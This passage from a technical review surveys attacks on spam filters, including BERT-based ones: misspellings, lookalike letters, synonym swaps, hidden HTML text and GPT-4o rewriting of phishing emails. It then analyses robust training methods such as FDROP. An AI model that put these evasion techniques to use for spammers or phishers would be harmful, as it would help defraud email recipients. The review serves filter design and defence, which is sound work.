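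| Salman and colleagues | One character in each common spam word | Fixed types of misspelling | SVM, two tree-based filters |
| Hummel and colleagues | A short, fixed sequence of edits | In advance, without optimisation | None |

Salman and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison. They trained all their filters on about 57,000 text messages. One filter was BERT, a neural language model already trained on a large amount of general text. On the test set, BERT caught 98.9% of spam and the SVM caught 90.5%, and each blocked about 0.3% of legitimate messages.

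They then altered a separate sample of 300 spam messages. Six of the attacks made visible changes, such as inserting a space or swapping two letters in a common spam word. Others added invisible characters or replaced letters with lookalikes from another alphabet. The table gives the percentage of spam that each filter still caught.

| Filter | Original messages | Visible changes | Invisible characters | Lookalike letters |
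|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 76.8 | 10.5–18.1 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| fastText | 96.9 | 70.7–76.3 | 33.4 | 33.4 |
| CNN | 85.5 | 35.9–42.6 | 32.1 | 32.1 |
| LSTM | 93.9 | 49.7–76.8 | 72.2 | 72.4 |
| BERT | 99.0 | 94.1–97.2 | 94.9 | 41.3 |

(A CNN looks for short patterns of neighbouring words, and an LSTM reads the words in order.)

Misspellings reduced BERT's detection much less than the SVM's. A misspelled word is usually not in the SVM's vocabulary, so misspelling a word amounts to deleting a feature. BERT can break an unfamiliar word into shorter pieces and use the words around it. Lookalike letters change those pieces too, and with them BERT's detection fell to 41%.

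Linearity alone does not explain the SVM's collapse. FastText, in its standard form, is also linear apart from an adjustment for length, and it still caught more than 70% of the visibly altered spam. It averages one learned vector per word and applies a linear classifier to the average, so each word has a fixed weight and the sum is divided by the number of words. The 300 original messages may also have been unusually hard for the SVM, which caught a smaller share of them than its 90.5% on the full test set would suggest.

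It is unclear where these results belong on a robustness curve, because Salman and colleagues' description of the attacker's limit doesn't match their formula. In the description, the attacker may alter one character in each of the 500 most frequent spam keywords, so a message with ten such words could have ten changes. The accompanying formula would allow only one altered word per message. If the experiments followed the formula, a single change was enough to hide most spam from the SVM.

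A neural filter's training matters as much as its type. Salman and colleagues also tested seven published models, most of them versions of BERT, that other people had trained to detect spam. When spam words had a space inserted, these models caught between 51% and 81% of the messages, while the BERT that Salman and colleagues had trained caught 94%. After they retrained it on examples of all the attacks, it caught 99.5% of the messages with lookalike letters, but it also blocked 0.8% of legitimate messages, up from 0.3%. Retraining on examples of only inserted letters and invisible characters raised detection of lookalike letters to 79.7%.

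*A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* reports accuracies of 97% to 99% for six email filters on mail from the Enron collection before any attack. Deleting high-scoring words, up to 3% of the collection, reduced these accuracies to between 65% and 86%. Replacing the words with a marker for unknown words reduced them to between 55% and 89%. About half of the test messages were spam, so a filter that missed all the spam and made no other mistakes would still be about 50% accurate.

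An LSTM and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, had the two lowest results, both 55%. The published columns for the two kinds of error appear to be swapped. If they are, each of these filters caught fewer than one spam message in ten.

The 3% budget applies to the collection as a whole, and the attacker uses it on the words with the highest spam scores, so an obvious spam message may lose far more than 3% of its words. The experiment also altered legitimate messages, which a spammer cannot do. These accuracies therefore can't be compared with the 30 to 50 changes in the TREC experiment.

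Adding text did less damage. Inserting one sentence from legitimate mail into each spam message lowered the accuracy of five of the six filters by 0.1 to 7 points. A 7-point drop means that the filter missed roughly an additional 15% of the spam. The CNN's published accuracy under this attack is 59%, but the paper's text describes all six filters as highly resilient to it, so the CNN's figures may be in the wrong row of the table.

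An active attacker needed about 10 to 20 words, which might be the length of one sentence, to get half of the blocked spam past Lowd and Meek's maxent filter. This may favour the neural filters, but the attacker chose those words by querying the maxent filter.

At the largest budgets, the attacker rewrites the whole message, and counting token changes no longer makes much sense. The same comparison included a test on 500 spam and 500 legitimate emails written by the language model GPT-3.5. Five filters were less than 46% accurate, which is worse than guessing, and DistilBERT reached 71%. The filters were trained on much older mail, and the legitimate emails were also machine-written, so unfamiliar writing probably caused some of the errors.

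All these results also depend on how well the attacker chose the changes. For a linear filter, making the changes with the largest gains first produces the worst case at every budget. For neural filters, researchers usually rely on a search that may miss the best attack, so the true worst-case curve can be well below the measured one. In the Enron experiment, with a 3% budget, the unknown-word attack reduced the LSTM's accuracy to 55% when the attacker chose words by their individual spam scores, but only to 87% with another scoring method.

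Salman and colleagues did not tailor their attacks to every filter either. One of the published BERT models caught 78% of the original spam but 89% of the same messages after the attacker inserted letters, so an attacker who could query that filter would have left the messages unchanged.

Hummel and colleagues' test gives even weaker evidence of robustness. Their DistilBERT filter was 98.75% accurate and caught 66 of the 71 spam messages in its test set. They altered a few spam messages by replacing some letters with digits, adding stray spaces and adding a closing phrase such as "Thanks for your time." The filter still caught every altered message, but the edits were fixed in advance, and random or fixed edits often fail against linear filters too.

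An experiment in the same paper, on images of handwritten digits, shows how much the search can matter. With the same limit on how far each pixel could change, a one-step attack reduced the classifier's accuracy from 98.6% to 60.2%, while a 20-step attack reduced it to 32.5%.

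## What limits the number of tokens a real spammer can change?

The robustness curves for the TREC mail come from altered feature vectors, not from rewritten emails. A spammer has to write an email that the recipient will understand and act on.

### Deletions and insertions have different limits

The offer limits what a spammer can delete. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined 2.9 million phishing emails, which try to trick people into giving away passwords or money, in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content*. In 73.0% of them, the sender wanted the recipient to follow a link. Others gave a phone number to call or an account to pay into. The spammer can change these details, but a message with none of them is useless.

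Some words are nearly as hard to give up. Graham, in *So Far, So Good*, asks how anyone could write a mortgage advertisement without "refinance", "lenders" or "mortgage", which had spam probabilities of 0.9612, 0.9862 and 0.9995 in his filter. In a filter that adds up log odds, their weights would be about 3.2, 4.3 and 7.6. A spammer who keeps all three words has to cancel their total of 15.1 points with other changes, such as adding 14 good words as strong as "thanks" (−1.1) in the earlier example.

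The number of words a spammer can insert is limited by how much unrelated text the recipient will tolerate, since insertions don't directly damage the offer. This tolerance depends partly on the length of the message. Park and colleagues found that extortion emails had a median length of 2,272 characters. A few extra words would be easy to overlook in an email that long but would stand out in a two-line delivery notice.

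A single budget for insertions and deletions is therefore a simplification. Suppose a message can lose two words and gain forty before it stops working. A budget of 42 would let a simulated attacker delete every bad word, while a budget of two would rule out almost all the insertions. Weighting deletions more heavily helps, but the attacker could still make fewer insertions and use the rest of the budget for a deletion that ruins the offer.

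Separate limits on deletions and insertions would be more realistic than a single limit, and for a filter with 0-or-1 features the worst case is just as easy to calculate. If the attacker can make up to d deletions and a insertions, the best attack uses the d deletions and the a insertions with the largest gains. Choosing d and a is difficult because they depend on how people read email.

### Replacing spam words with synonyms

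A spammer can replace a bad word with a synonym and keep roughly the same meaning. Karlberger, Bayler and colleagues automated this attack in *Exploiting Redundancy in Natural Language to Penetrate Bayesian Spam Filters* (2007). They first trained the Bayesian component of SpamAssassin, a free filter, on about 18,000 spam and 12,000 legitimate messages, and used it to look up each word's spam probability.

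For each word with a spam probability above a chosen threshold, the program identified the word's role in the sentence and, if possible, its meaning. It then searched WordNet for synonyms and more general terms with a lower spam probability, and chose either the one with the lowest probability or a random one. In one version, if it found none and the original word's spam probability was above 95%, it replaced a letter in the word with a similar-looking character.

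The test used 100 spam messages from May 2007, reduced to their subject lines and plain text. The table shows how many messages each filter failed to recognise as spam.

| Changes to the messages | SpamAssassin | DSPAM | Gmail |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 25 | 15 |
| Words above 80%, lowest-scoring synonym | 30 | 46 | 22 |
| Words above 60%, lowest-scoring synonym | 31 | 53 | 23 |
| Words above 60%, random synonym | 32 | 54 | 21 |
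| Words above 60%, lowest-scoring synonym, some letters replaced | 32 | 56 | 23 |

The attack more than doubled the number of messages that DSPAM missed, but had much less effect on SpamAssassin and Gmail. SpamAssassin adds points from its Bayesian component to points from other rules and marks a message as spam at 5 points. Some of the links in the test messages were on block lists and scored more than 10 points each. The Bayesian component can subtract at most 2.6 points, so no choice of words could have brought those messages below 5 unless other rules also subtracted points.

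The Bayesian component was easier to fool. Before the attack, it gave 30% of the messages its highest spam score and 10% its lowest. After the version of the attack that replaced letters, it gave 2% the highest score and 25% the lowest.

The experiment also gives a rough idea of how many words a spammer can replace. With the 60% threshold, the program tried to replace an average of 36 words per message and found no synonym for 23% of them. That leaves at most about 28 replacements, or up to 56 feature changes, since each replacement can change two features. Detection in the TREC experiment fell to zero at 30 to 50 changes, but in this experiment DSPAM still caught 44 of the 100 messages. The two experiments used different mail and filters. In addition, a synonym is rarely the best possible insertion, and the program chose words using SpamAssassin's probabilities, not DSPAM's.

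Even 28 changes may be too many for a message that has to make sense. The program's substitutes included "nexus" for "link", "locomote" for "go" and "stymie" for "embarrass". In a diet advertisement, it changed "weight loss results" to "weight passing results". Karlberger and colleagues suggested generating several versions and having a person pick the ones that sounded reasonable. They measured how many messages got past the filter, but not whether people would still have bought the product after reading them.

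### When a misspelling becomes a feature

Brand names have no synonyms, so a spammer who wants to hide one has to disguise it. *A Suffix Tree Approach to Email Filtering* reproduces a real spam message that lists eight drugs with full stops inside their names, such as "Vi.agr.a". A person can still read the names, but a filter that looks up whole words ignores them until it has learned the new spellings.

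In the example from earlier sections, "pills" has a weight of 0.9, so disguising it lowers the score by 0.9 if the new spelling isn't in the filter's vocabulary. Suppose the filter retrains on spam that contains "pi.lls" and gives that spelling a weight of 2.0. The same disguise now raises the score by 1.1, so the spammer would do better to write "pills".

Spammers can easily produce new spellings. Putting full stops in one or more of the five gaps between the letters of a six-letter name gives 31 disguised versions. But if a filter removes the punctuation before looking up the word, none of the 31 changes any feature. *A Suffix Tree Approach to Email Filtering* recommends mapping disguised words back to the originals in this way. It also points out that a character-level filter can still recognise fragments such as "medica" in "medica.tions".

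Adding letter replacement to the synonym attack got just one more message past SpamAssassin and three more past DSPAM, and it made no difference to Gmail. Karlberger and colleagues concluded that filters are quite robust to simple character substitutions. Their test gives only modest support for this, because the program replaced letters only in words that had a very high spam probability and no better synonym.

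### Text that only the filter reads

Spammers can avoid much of this trade-off by showing the filter and the recipient different text. Most email programs display HTML, the formatting language of web pages, which lets spammers add invisible text to confuse the filter. Security researchers call this "hidden text salting."

Betts, Biddle and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Content Concealment in Email*, looked for hidden content in an archive of spam sent to decoy addresses between 2003 and 2018. They extracted the text from each email's source, as a simple filter might, and compared it with the text on the rendered page, which they read using optical character recognition (OCR), a method of extracting text from images. They then inspected 984 emails by hand and found hidden content in 370.

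| What the sender did | Emails | Effect on a filter that reads the source |
|---|---|---|
| Added a hidden paragraph | 214 | Inserts many tokens |
| Disrupted a word with hidden characters | 186 | Deletes a token and may insert fragments |
| Inserted hidden words into a sentence | 23 | Inserts a few tokens and breaks up phrases |

Some emails fall into more than one row. Hidden paragraphs remove most of the limit on insertions, because the recipient doesn't see them. Disrupted words do the same for deletions, because "pills" looks normal on screen while the filter finds only fragments. If adding a whole paragraph this way takes almost no effort, the previous section's lower bound on the attacker's effort is close to zero.

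None of the sampled emails from after 2011 contained hidden words inserted into sentences. Betts and colleagues suggest that this method may have worked less well, or that choosing the right words required too much knowledge of the filter. Breaking up a phrase would also do nothing against a filter that scores each word separately.

They measured how much the two versions of each email differed by the share of words that appeared in only one of them. This averaged 22% for emails with hidden content. If everything on the screen also appeared in the source, an email at this average would have about 28 distinct hidden words for every 100 distinct visible ones. The true number is probably lower, because OCR makes mistakes and even emails with nothing hidden averaged 7%. For comparison, Lowd and Meek's First-N attack needed 20 good words to get half the blocked spam past their maxent filter, while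 the best passive attack needed 149.

The 370 emails are 37.6% of the sample, but this is not an estimate of how much spam contains hidden text, because Betts and colleagues deliberately sampled across different years, lengths and amounts of mismatch instead of drawing emails at random. They then discarded about a third of the emails because of language or processing errors. Most of the discarded emails had large mismatches, so the final sample underrepresents such emails. About 60% of the emails in the archive from those years contained no HTML for the recipient's email program to display, so they couldn't hide text this way.

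### How common hidden text is now

*Measuring Modern Phishing Tactics* (Dalmiere, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives the best recent figures, based on 386 phishing emails that people reported to a French organisation in 2024. Invisible meaningful text, such as news articles or passages from Wikipedia, appeared in 15.3% of them, and long invisible strings of random characters appeared in 15.1%. Roughly a quarter had at least one of the two. Only 4.2% had words split by invisible formatting. The sample is small and consists of phishing that users noticed, so the figures may not apply to spam in general.

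Reports from security companies suggest that the practice is widespread, but they don't give a comparable rate. In January 2025, Cisco's security research group, Talos, reported an increase in hidden text salting. A later report, *Too salty to handle*, covers monitoring from March 2024 to July 2025 and describes hidden content as far more common in spam than in legitimate mail. The comparison used emails that customers had reclassified, which may differ from ordinary mail.

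*Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters seen in over a million* (2026), from the email security vendor Barracuda, reports more than one million such phishing attacks between April and mid-July 2026, all with a retail theme. Without the total number of emails Barracuda examined, the count is little evidence of how common the technique is. The messages contained hidden stories and project notes, with harmless words such as "puppy" and "book". In Barracuda's example, a 20-word link is placed inside a 400-word invisible story, which would be far more insertions than most of the attacks in Lowd and Meek's experiments needed.

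Adding that much text doesn't guarantee success. Dalmiere and colleagues ran their emails through SpamAssassin and found no significant association between hidden text and the spam score, but the estimate was so uncertain that hidden text could have raised or lowered the score. They compared different emails rather than the same email with and without its hidden text. If spammers hide text mainly in messages that would otherwise score highly, this comparison would understate how much it helps them.

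### Reading what the recipient sees

A filter can counter these tricks by rendering the message and classifying only the visible text. Hidden insertions then have no effect on the score, and a word broken up by invisible characters counts as the original word. The spammer can still change the wording, but the recipient will see every change.

Rendering helps the sender even more when the message is in an image, as it was in 47.0% of the emails in Dalmiere and colleagues' sample. This hides every bad word in the image from a text-only filter, while the recipient can still read the offer. Counting token changes makes little sense here, because one edit can remove the whole advertisement from the feature vector. In the SpamAssassin test, putting the text in an image was associated with a score about 0.6 points lower, although the evidence for this difference was borderline.

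Hossary and Tomasin (2025), in *VBSF*, tested rendering on 4,009 legitimate emails and 3,800 spam emails. They trained several classifiers twice, once on the source text and once on text that OCR read from the rendered emails. With the OCR text, accuracy rose from 94% to 96% for naive Bayes, from 96% to 97% for logistic regression and from 80% to 96% for an SVM.

These gains are hard to attribute to the removal of hidden text, because Hossary and Tomasin had modified only a few samples by hand to include spam tricks, and their mail came from older public collections. The SVM's improvement also needs another explanation, because logistic regression was 96% accurate on the same source text. The SVM's training or settings probably contributed to its poor result. A better test would use the same messages with and without hidden text, and count how many get past each version of the filter.

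OCR also takes a lot of computing power. Betts and colleagues thought it might take too much for filtering live mail and saw it mainly as a research tool. Cisco Talos recommends removing hidden text from the source before analysis, which takes less computing power. This is difficult because whether a word is visible can depend on formatting elsewhere in the message, including the background behind the word.

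A filter shouldn't block every email that contains hidden content, because legitimate companies hide tracking images and send separate layouts for phones and larger screens, only one of which the recipient sees. Ignoring the hidden text is safer. The filter can still use a large mismatch between the source and the visible text as one sign of spam, and it should keep checking where the links lead, since that may not be visible on the page.

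The sender can also change an email's images after the filter has checked it if they are stored on a web server, because the email program downloads them when the recipient opens the message. Betts and colleagues excluded about 1.26 million emails from their study because they could no longer know what the recipients had seen.

### Rewriting by language models

If the filter reads only visible text, the spammer has to change the wording that recipients see. Graham thought rewriting spam in less spam-like language was the only trick on his list likely to succeed, but so much work that a spammer might as well find a more legitimate business. Language models have greatly reduced that work.

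In *Next-Generation Phishing*, Afane, Wei and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o rewrite 600 phishing emails of up to 350 characters. The model was given instructions, either alone or with three sample rewrites. The table shows how many emails each filter missed, assuming that the published headings for missed phishing and wrongly blocked mail are swapped, as they appear to be.

| Filter | Original emails | Rewritten from instructions | Rewritten with examples |
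|---|---|---|---|
| SpamAssassin | 24 | 55 | 135 |
| Naive Bayes | 33 | 82 | 182 |

With examples, rewriting raised the share of phishing that got through from 4% to 22.5% for SpamAssassin and from 5.5% to about 30% for naive Bayes. Both filters still caught most of the messages, even though the model was free to change almost every word. A fluent rewrite has to keep the same request, and it doesn't necessarily make the changes that would help the attacker most. Afane and colleagues found that words like "login" still appeared often. An attacker who also sent test messages could probably do better, but the experiment didn't include this.

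Rewriting spam with a language model is cheap. *Investigating the Effectiveness of Bayesian Spam Filters in Detecting LLM-modified Spam Mails* (Josten and Weis, 2024) describes language models as inexpensive to use, and Afane and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which models wrote personalised phishing emails for a fraction of a cent each. At that price, a million different messages would cost less than $10,000. A spammer who sends everyone the same text needs only one rewrite.

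Graham also warned that a spammer's euphemisms must differ from those of every previous spammer, because the filter will already have learned the old ones. A thesaurus offers few alternatives. Karlberger and colleagues found fewer than two synonyms per word on average, although combining them still gave about 992 versions of each message. A language model can change the sentences as well as the words, so a spammer can use one to reword a message whenever the filter learns the current wording.

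## Can a filter be trained to withstand the deletion of K features?

No matter how a spammer rewords a message, the new version usually lacks some of the words that marked the original as spam. A filter's designer can't know in advance which words will disappear, but can train the filter on the assumption that each message will lose the ones that matter most. Globerson and Roweis (2006) based their training method, FDROP, on this assumption in *Nightmare at Test Time*.

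One approach treats training as a game between two players. The first player chooses the filter's weights. The second, the adversary, knows the weights and deletes from each training message the K features whose removal harms the filter most. The first player wants the weights that give the lowest loss after these deletions.

The method was also meant to handle features that disappear without an attacker. A word such as "hurricane" may be a strong sign of spam in the training messages and then drop out of use, and a digital camera may develop dead pixels. A classifier that relied heavily on the missing feature would then make mistakes. A designer who prepares for the worst case doesn't have to guess how features will disappear.

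### The loss after the worst K deletions

FDROP replaces the SVM's hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y · score), with the largest hinge loss that the adversary can cause:

worst-case loss = max over α of max(0, 1 − y(b + Σⱼ wⱼxⱼ(1 − αⱼ)))

Here y is the label (+1 for spam), αⱼ is 1 if the adversary deletes feature j and 0 otherwise, and exactly K of the αⱼ are 1.

Let cⱼ = y wⱼxⱼ be the contribution of feature j, the amount it adds towards the correct verdict. Deleting a feature removes its contribution, so the adversary does best by deleting the K features with the largest contributions. If s is the sum of those K contributions, then

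worst-case loss = max(0, 1 − y · score + s)

The adversary deletes the K highest-weighted words from a spam message, as a spammer who knew the weights would. If the message has fewer than K bad words, the adversary can use the remaining deletions on absent words, which contribute nothing, so the rule effectively allows up to K deletions.

The table applies this to the earlier message with a margin of 2.6. The first filter has the original weights, from 1.6 for "free" down to 0.3 for "now". The second has the same bias but gives all five words a weight of 0.8, so the unaltered message gets the same score.

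| K | Original weights: score left | Original weights: loss | Equal weights: score left | Equal weights: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6 | 0 | 2.6 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.8 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.6 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The ordinary hinge loss is zero for both filters, so minimizing it favors neither. With K = 2, the loss is 0.9 for the first filter and zero for the second, so training moves towards equal weights unless relying on "free" lowers the loss on other messages.

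The adversary also deletes good words from the legitimate training messages, which no spammer can do. Training against these deletions may protect legitimate senders who happen to leave out their usual words, but it may also make the filter catch less spam.

### Turning the game into one minimisation

The full training problem is to minimise

½(w₁² + … + w_d²) + C × (sum of the worst-case losses)

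where d is the number of features. The difficulty is the maximum inside each loss. One could write a separate constraint for every set of features the adversary might delete, but there are about 43 billion ways to delete 10 features out of 57, and each training message would need its own list. Globerson and Roweis avoid this in two steps.

The first step is to let the adversary delete fractions of features, so that each αⱼ can be any number from 0 to 1 as long as they add up to K. This doesn't help the adversary. Moving part of a deletion from a feature with a smaller contribution to one with a larger contribution never reduces the damage, so deleting the K largest contributions in full is still optimal. The damage s is now the solution of a linear program, a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints:

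s = max Σⱼ αⱼcⱼ, subject to 0 ≤ αⱼ ≤ 1 and Σⱼ αⱼ = K

The second step replaces this maximisation with its dual, a minimisation problem that has the same optimal value:

s = min (Kz + Σⱼ vⱼ), subject to vⱼ ≥ 0 and z + vⱼ ≥ cⱼ

Here z acts as a flat allowance for each deletion, and vⱼ as a supplement for any feature that contributes more than z. Every contribution is at most z + vⱼ, so the K largest can't add up to more than Kz + Σⱼ vⱼ. Setting z to the Kth largest contribution makes the two sides equal. In the example with K = 2, z is 0.9 (the weight of "pills") and the supplement for "free" is 0.7, so the total is 2 × 0.9 + 0.7 = 2.5, the combined weight of the two words.

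Both players' problems are now minimisations, so they can become one. For training messages i = 1, …, n, FDROP is

minimise ½ Σⱼ wⱼ² + C Σᵢ ξᵢ

subject to

ξᵢ ≥ 1 − yᵢ · score(xᵢ) + Kzᵢ + Σⱼ vᵢⱼ

zᵢ + vᵢⱼ ≥ yᵢwⱼxᵢⱼ

ξᵢ ≥ 0 and vᵢⱼ ≥ 0

where ξᵢ is the worst-case loss for message i. The adversary may not delete the bias. This is a convex quadratic program, so standard software can find the best weights, and with K = 0 it is the ordinary SVM.

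The program's drawback is its size. It uses a separate vᵢⱼ for each feature of each message, so it has on the order of n × d variables, compared with n + d for an SVM. Globerson and Roweis considered it feasible for about 1,000 messages and 1,000 features. A filter with 290,000 features and 500,000 training messages, like the ones Lowd and Meek attacked, would need about 145 billion variables.

Globerson, Teo and colleagues largely removed this limit in a chapter of *Dataset Shift* (Quiñonero Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2008). Their faster method keeps only the weights as variables and repeats three steps:

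1. With the current weights, it ranks each message's contributions and deletes the K largest.
2. It calculates how the total loss would change if each weight changed slightly. Because the loss is convex, this gives a linear function that never exceeds the true loss.
3. It finds new weights by minimising the weight penalty plus C times the highest of all the linear functions found so far.

The method stops when this lower bound is close enough to the true value, which took at most a few hundred rounds. Memory and running time per round grow in proportion to n × d.

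In the second step, a deleted word has no effect on the loss, so the message does not change that word's weight. With K = 2, the example message would raise the weights of "offer", "click" and "now", which an attacker would leave in, but not those of "free" and "pills".

### Tests on spam

Globerson and Roweis tested FDROP on two collections of email. SpamBase, a public dataset, has 4,601 emails, 39.4% of them spam, with 57 features each. The other, taken from the mailbox of one of the two researchers, has 5,000 emails, 40% of them spam, with 185 features each. In each test, they trained FDROP and an SVM on only 50 emails, used 200 more to choose settings such as K, and measured the error rate on another 300 after deleting up to 50 features from each email.

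On SpamBase, FDROP made fewer errors than the SVM even when no features were deleted. On the private collection, it did better for up to about 20 deletions. After that, the error rates of both filters converged on the share of spam in the data, which is the error rate of a filter that delivers every message.

These results provide little evidence of how the filter would fare against a determined spammer, because the deletions were random. Dekel and Shamir (2008), who repeated the test in *Learning to Classify with Missing and Corrupted Features*, describe the procedure as deleting a given number of non-zero features from each message, all equally likely to be chosen. This is much milder than the attack FDROP is designed to withstand. Deleting three of the five words in the example message at random gets it past the filter only half the time, while an attacker who knows the weights always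 succeeds.

The small training set also favours FDROP. With 57 features and 50 messages, an SVM can easily give a large weight to a word that appeared in several spam messages by chance. Globerson and Roweis suggest this kind of overfitting as one explanation for FDROP's lead on unaltered mail. Someone with 250 labelled emails would normally train on most of them instead of keeping 200 for choosing settings, and the SVM would probably benefit more than FDROP from the extra examples.

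The *Dataset Shift* chapter reports a larger test, with 4,000 training emails from one source, 7,500 test emails from three other people's inboxes and a vocabulary of 206,908 words. FDROP was 86.63% accurate and the SVM was 77.20% accurate. The settings were chosen using a separate set of emails, and the best value of K was 14.

This is a large improvement, but nobody had deleted any words from the test messages. FDROP performed better on mail from new users, whose vocabulary presumably differed from that of the training mail. This is useful for a filter that serves many people, but it doesn't show how many deliberate deletions the filter could withstand.

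### Features of unequal value

FDROP counts every deletion equally. Dekel and Shamir instead give each feature j a value vⱼ and let the adversary delete any set of features whose total value is at most N. Words that are harder for a spammer to give up can have higher values, so deleting them uses more of the adversary's budget.

Their training problem looks at the features that survive. Let V(J) be the total value of a surviving set J, and let P be the value that must survive even the worst attack, which is the total value of all features minus N. For every set J the adversary could leave, the filter should satisfy

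y(b + Σ_{j in J} wⱼxⱼ) ≥ V(J)/P − ξ

and training minimises the average shortfall ξ. With 57 features of value 1 and N = 6, P is 51. A message that loses six features should still score at least 1 on the correct side of the boundary, while an intact message should score at least 57/51, or about 1.12. The filter therefore also has a reason to be more confident when the adversary does less damage.

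The second difference from FDROP is the regularisation. Dekel and Shamir replace the penalty on squared weights with a maximum size for every weight, arguing that a squared penalty still allows one very large weight if the others are small. A maximum weight fits the problem well, because an attacker needs at least m / w_max changes to get a spam message with margin m past the filter.

As with FDROP, listing every possible attack would take far too many constraints, so they let the adversary delete fractions of features and then take the dual. The result is a linear program, again with on the order of n × d variables. If every feature has a value of 0 or 1, this program is equivalent to the original problem. With other values, the adversary faces a knapsack problem, and deleting a fraction of one feature can use up the last of the budget. The filter is then trained against a slightly stronger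 attack than the rules allow, but this raises the average loss by at most the maximum weight, provided that no message's feature vector is longer than 1.

They also propose an online variant, which processes one message at a time and needs very little memory. The adversary deletes the features whose loss does the most damage, and if the remaining ones don't give a high enough score, the algorithm adjusts their weights by a small fixed step towards the correct answer. It then lowers any weight above the maximum to the maximum. The final filter averages the weights from all the steps.

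Dekel and Shamir illustrated the problem these methods address with a small artificial test. They created 1,000 examples with 20 ordinary features, flipped a fifth of the labels at random, then added two features that copied the label. After they removed both copies from the test data, the SVM's error rate was 47.7%, almost as bad as guessing. The linear program, with N high enough to cover the loss of both copies, had an error rate of 22%, close to the 20% that the flipped labels made unavoidable.

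Dekel and Shamir ran two kinds of test on SpamBase. In the first, with 50 training emails and random deletions, they reported a clear advantage over both FDROP and the SVM. In the second, a simulated adversary that knew the weights deleted the most valuable features first, and both of Dekel and Shamir's methods made fewer errors than the SVM. The second test did not include FDROP.

Dekel, Shamir and Xiao (2009) filled this gap in a longer paper with the same title, comparing the linear program, the online variant, the SVM and a faster version of Globerson and Roweis's method against an adversary that knew the weights. On SpamBase, all three robust methods beat the SVM, with no clear difference between them. The newer methods did better on images of handwritten digits, where neighbouring pixels carry much the same information, so a filter can rely on some when others are missing.

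Dekel and colleagues attribute the tie to SpamBase's limited redundancy, although in the 2008 paper they had expected the dataset to contain a lot of it. A maximum weight might help more in a text filter, whose thousands of words should provide more redundancy than SpamBase's 57 features, but they didn't test this. Their adversary also altered legitimate test messages, so the error rates combine missed spam with mistakes that a spammer could not have caused.

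The values are another weak point for spam filtering. Dekel and colleagues based each feature's value on how much it reveals about the label, which assumes that the most informative words are the hardest to remove. That is plausible for "mortgage" in a mortgage advertisement, but a word such as "click" could be just as informative and much easier to replace. This hardly mattered on SpamBase, because the values came out nearly equal.

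Dekel and colleagues expected that even a robust filter would eventually fail against a spammer who kept finding new words to disguise, and that the defender would then have to design new features and retrain. A filter that spreads its weight over many features would take longer to fail.

### Training for random deletions

Preparing for the worst case may be too cautious if most missing words are not the result of an attack. In *Marginalizing Corrupted Features*, van der Maaten, Chen and colleagues (2014) instead train a classifier on random deletions. Their method deletes each feature with probability q and minimises the average loss over all possible results. This is like training on infinitely many damaged copies of every message, but for some loss functions the average can be calculated exactly without creating the copies.

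The formula is simplest for the squared loss, (score − y)². Suppose the method divides the surviving features by 1 − q, so that deletions don't change the expected score. The average loss for one message is then

(score − y)² + [q / (1 − q)] × Σⱼ wⱼ²xⱼ²

With 0-or-1 features, the second term adds up the squared weights of the words in the message. Like ordinary regularisation, it penalises large weights, but it penalises the weights of common words more because those words appear in more messages. With q = 0.2, the penalty for the example message is 1.05 with the original weights and 0.80 with equal weights, so this method also favours spreading the weight across words.

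Training with random deletion prepares a filter much less for a targeted attack, however. At q = 0.2, the chance of deleting both "free" and "pills" is only 4%, so that combination has little influence on the average. FDROP with K = 2 assumes that both words are always deleted.

Van der Maaten and colleagues consider the worst case very unlikely in practice, and they criticise methods that prepare for it for being complex and computationally demanding. The training time of their own method grows only linearly with the number of messages, and they report that it can improve accuracy on ordinary data as well as robustness to missing features. They argue that random deletion is a good model of writers who happen to choose different words.

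That argument is reasonable for news articles or broken sensors, but spammers choose which words to disguise. They rarely know the filter's weights, so their deletions probably do less damage than FDROP assumes. They probably still do considerably more damage than random deletions, because anyone can guess that a filter will look for the name of a drug.

### How large should K be?

Globerson and Roweis tried several values of K and kept the one that gave the fewest errors on held-out examples. In their digit experiments, they first deleted as many pixels from these examples as from the test data, and the best K rose with the number of deletions. For distinguishing 4s from 7s with 50 pixels deleted, the best K was about 25. It was lower than 50 presumably because the deletions were random, and 25 well-chosen deletions can do as much harm as a larger number of random ones.

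The designer of a spam filter must choose K without knowing how many words spammers will delete. If the designer compares values of K only on unaltered messages, K = 0 may well score best, even if a slightly less accurate filter would be much harder to evade. The designer could instead apply worst-case deletions to the spam in this set and compare detection at several budgets. Evidence about real rewriting, such as Karlberger and colleagues' synonym experiment, can help the designer decide which budgets to try.

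A large K can hurt accuracy. The *Dataset Shift* chapter warns that if features rarely disappear or the training set is already large enough, the adversary may be too strong, making the filter less accurate than an SVM. Short messages can cause this. With K = 5, the adversary deletes every word of the example message and leaves only the bias of −1.4. No change to the words' weights could reduce the loss, so the filter learns nothing about spam words from the message. Training on it only raises the bias, which makes the filter more likely to block legitimate mail.

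The same K can be far too large for a two-line message and too small for a long one. The quadratic program allows K to vary between messages, so a designer could set it in proportion to the number of words. None of these papers tested this.

Globerson and Roweis also considered a milder adversary, who must delete the same K features from every message. This model might suit a word that goes out of fashion, and the filter would not have to prepare for a different worst case in each email. But the worst set of features is harder to find, because the adversary can no longer rank the words of each message separately. Globerson and Roweis knew of no efficient way to find it, and trying every set is infeasible when K is around 10, as their experiments often required.

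Training with K = 14, or any other value, doesn't guarantee that the filter will block every spam message after that many deletions, because training minimises the total loss and some messages may still have a large one. The designer can check by calculating the minimum number of deletions that would get each spam message past the filter.

### Why insertions still work

Even a filter that passes this check for every message may be easy to evade with good words. FDROP's loss for a spam message depends only on the words in it, because an absent word contributes zero whatever its weight. In the example, giving all five spam words a weight of 0.8 increased the number of deletions needed from three to four, but the same four insertions still get the message past the filter.

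FDROP may help a little against good-word insertion, although it was not designed to. During training, its adversary deletes good words from legitimate messages, which discourages the filter from relying on just a few of them and could leave a spammer with fewer very strong words to insert. Dekel and Shamir's maximum weight also applies to good words. However, neither method accounts for a spammer who adds dozens of good words to one message or replaces bad words with them.

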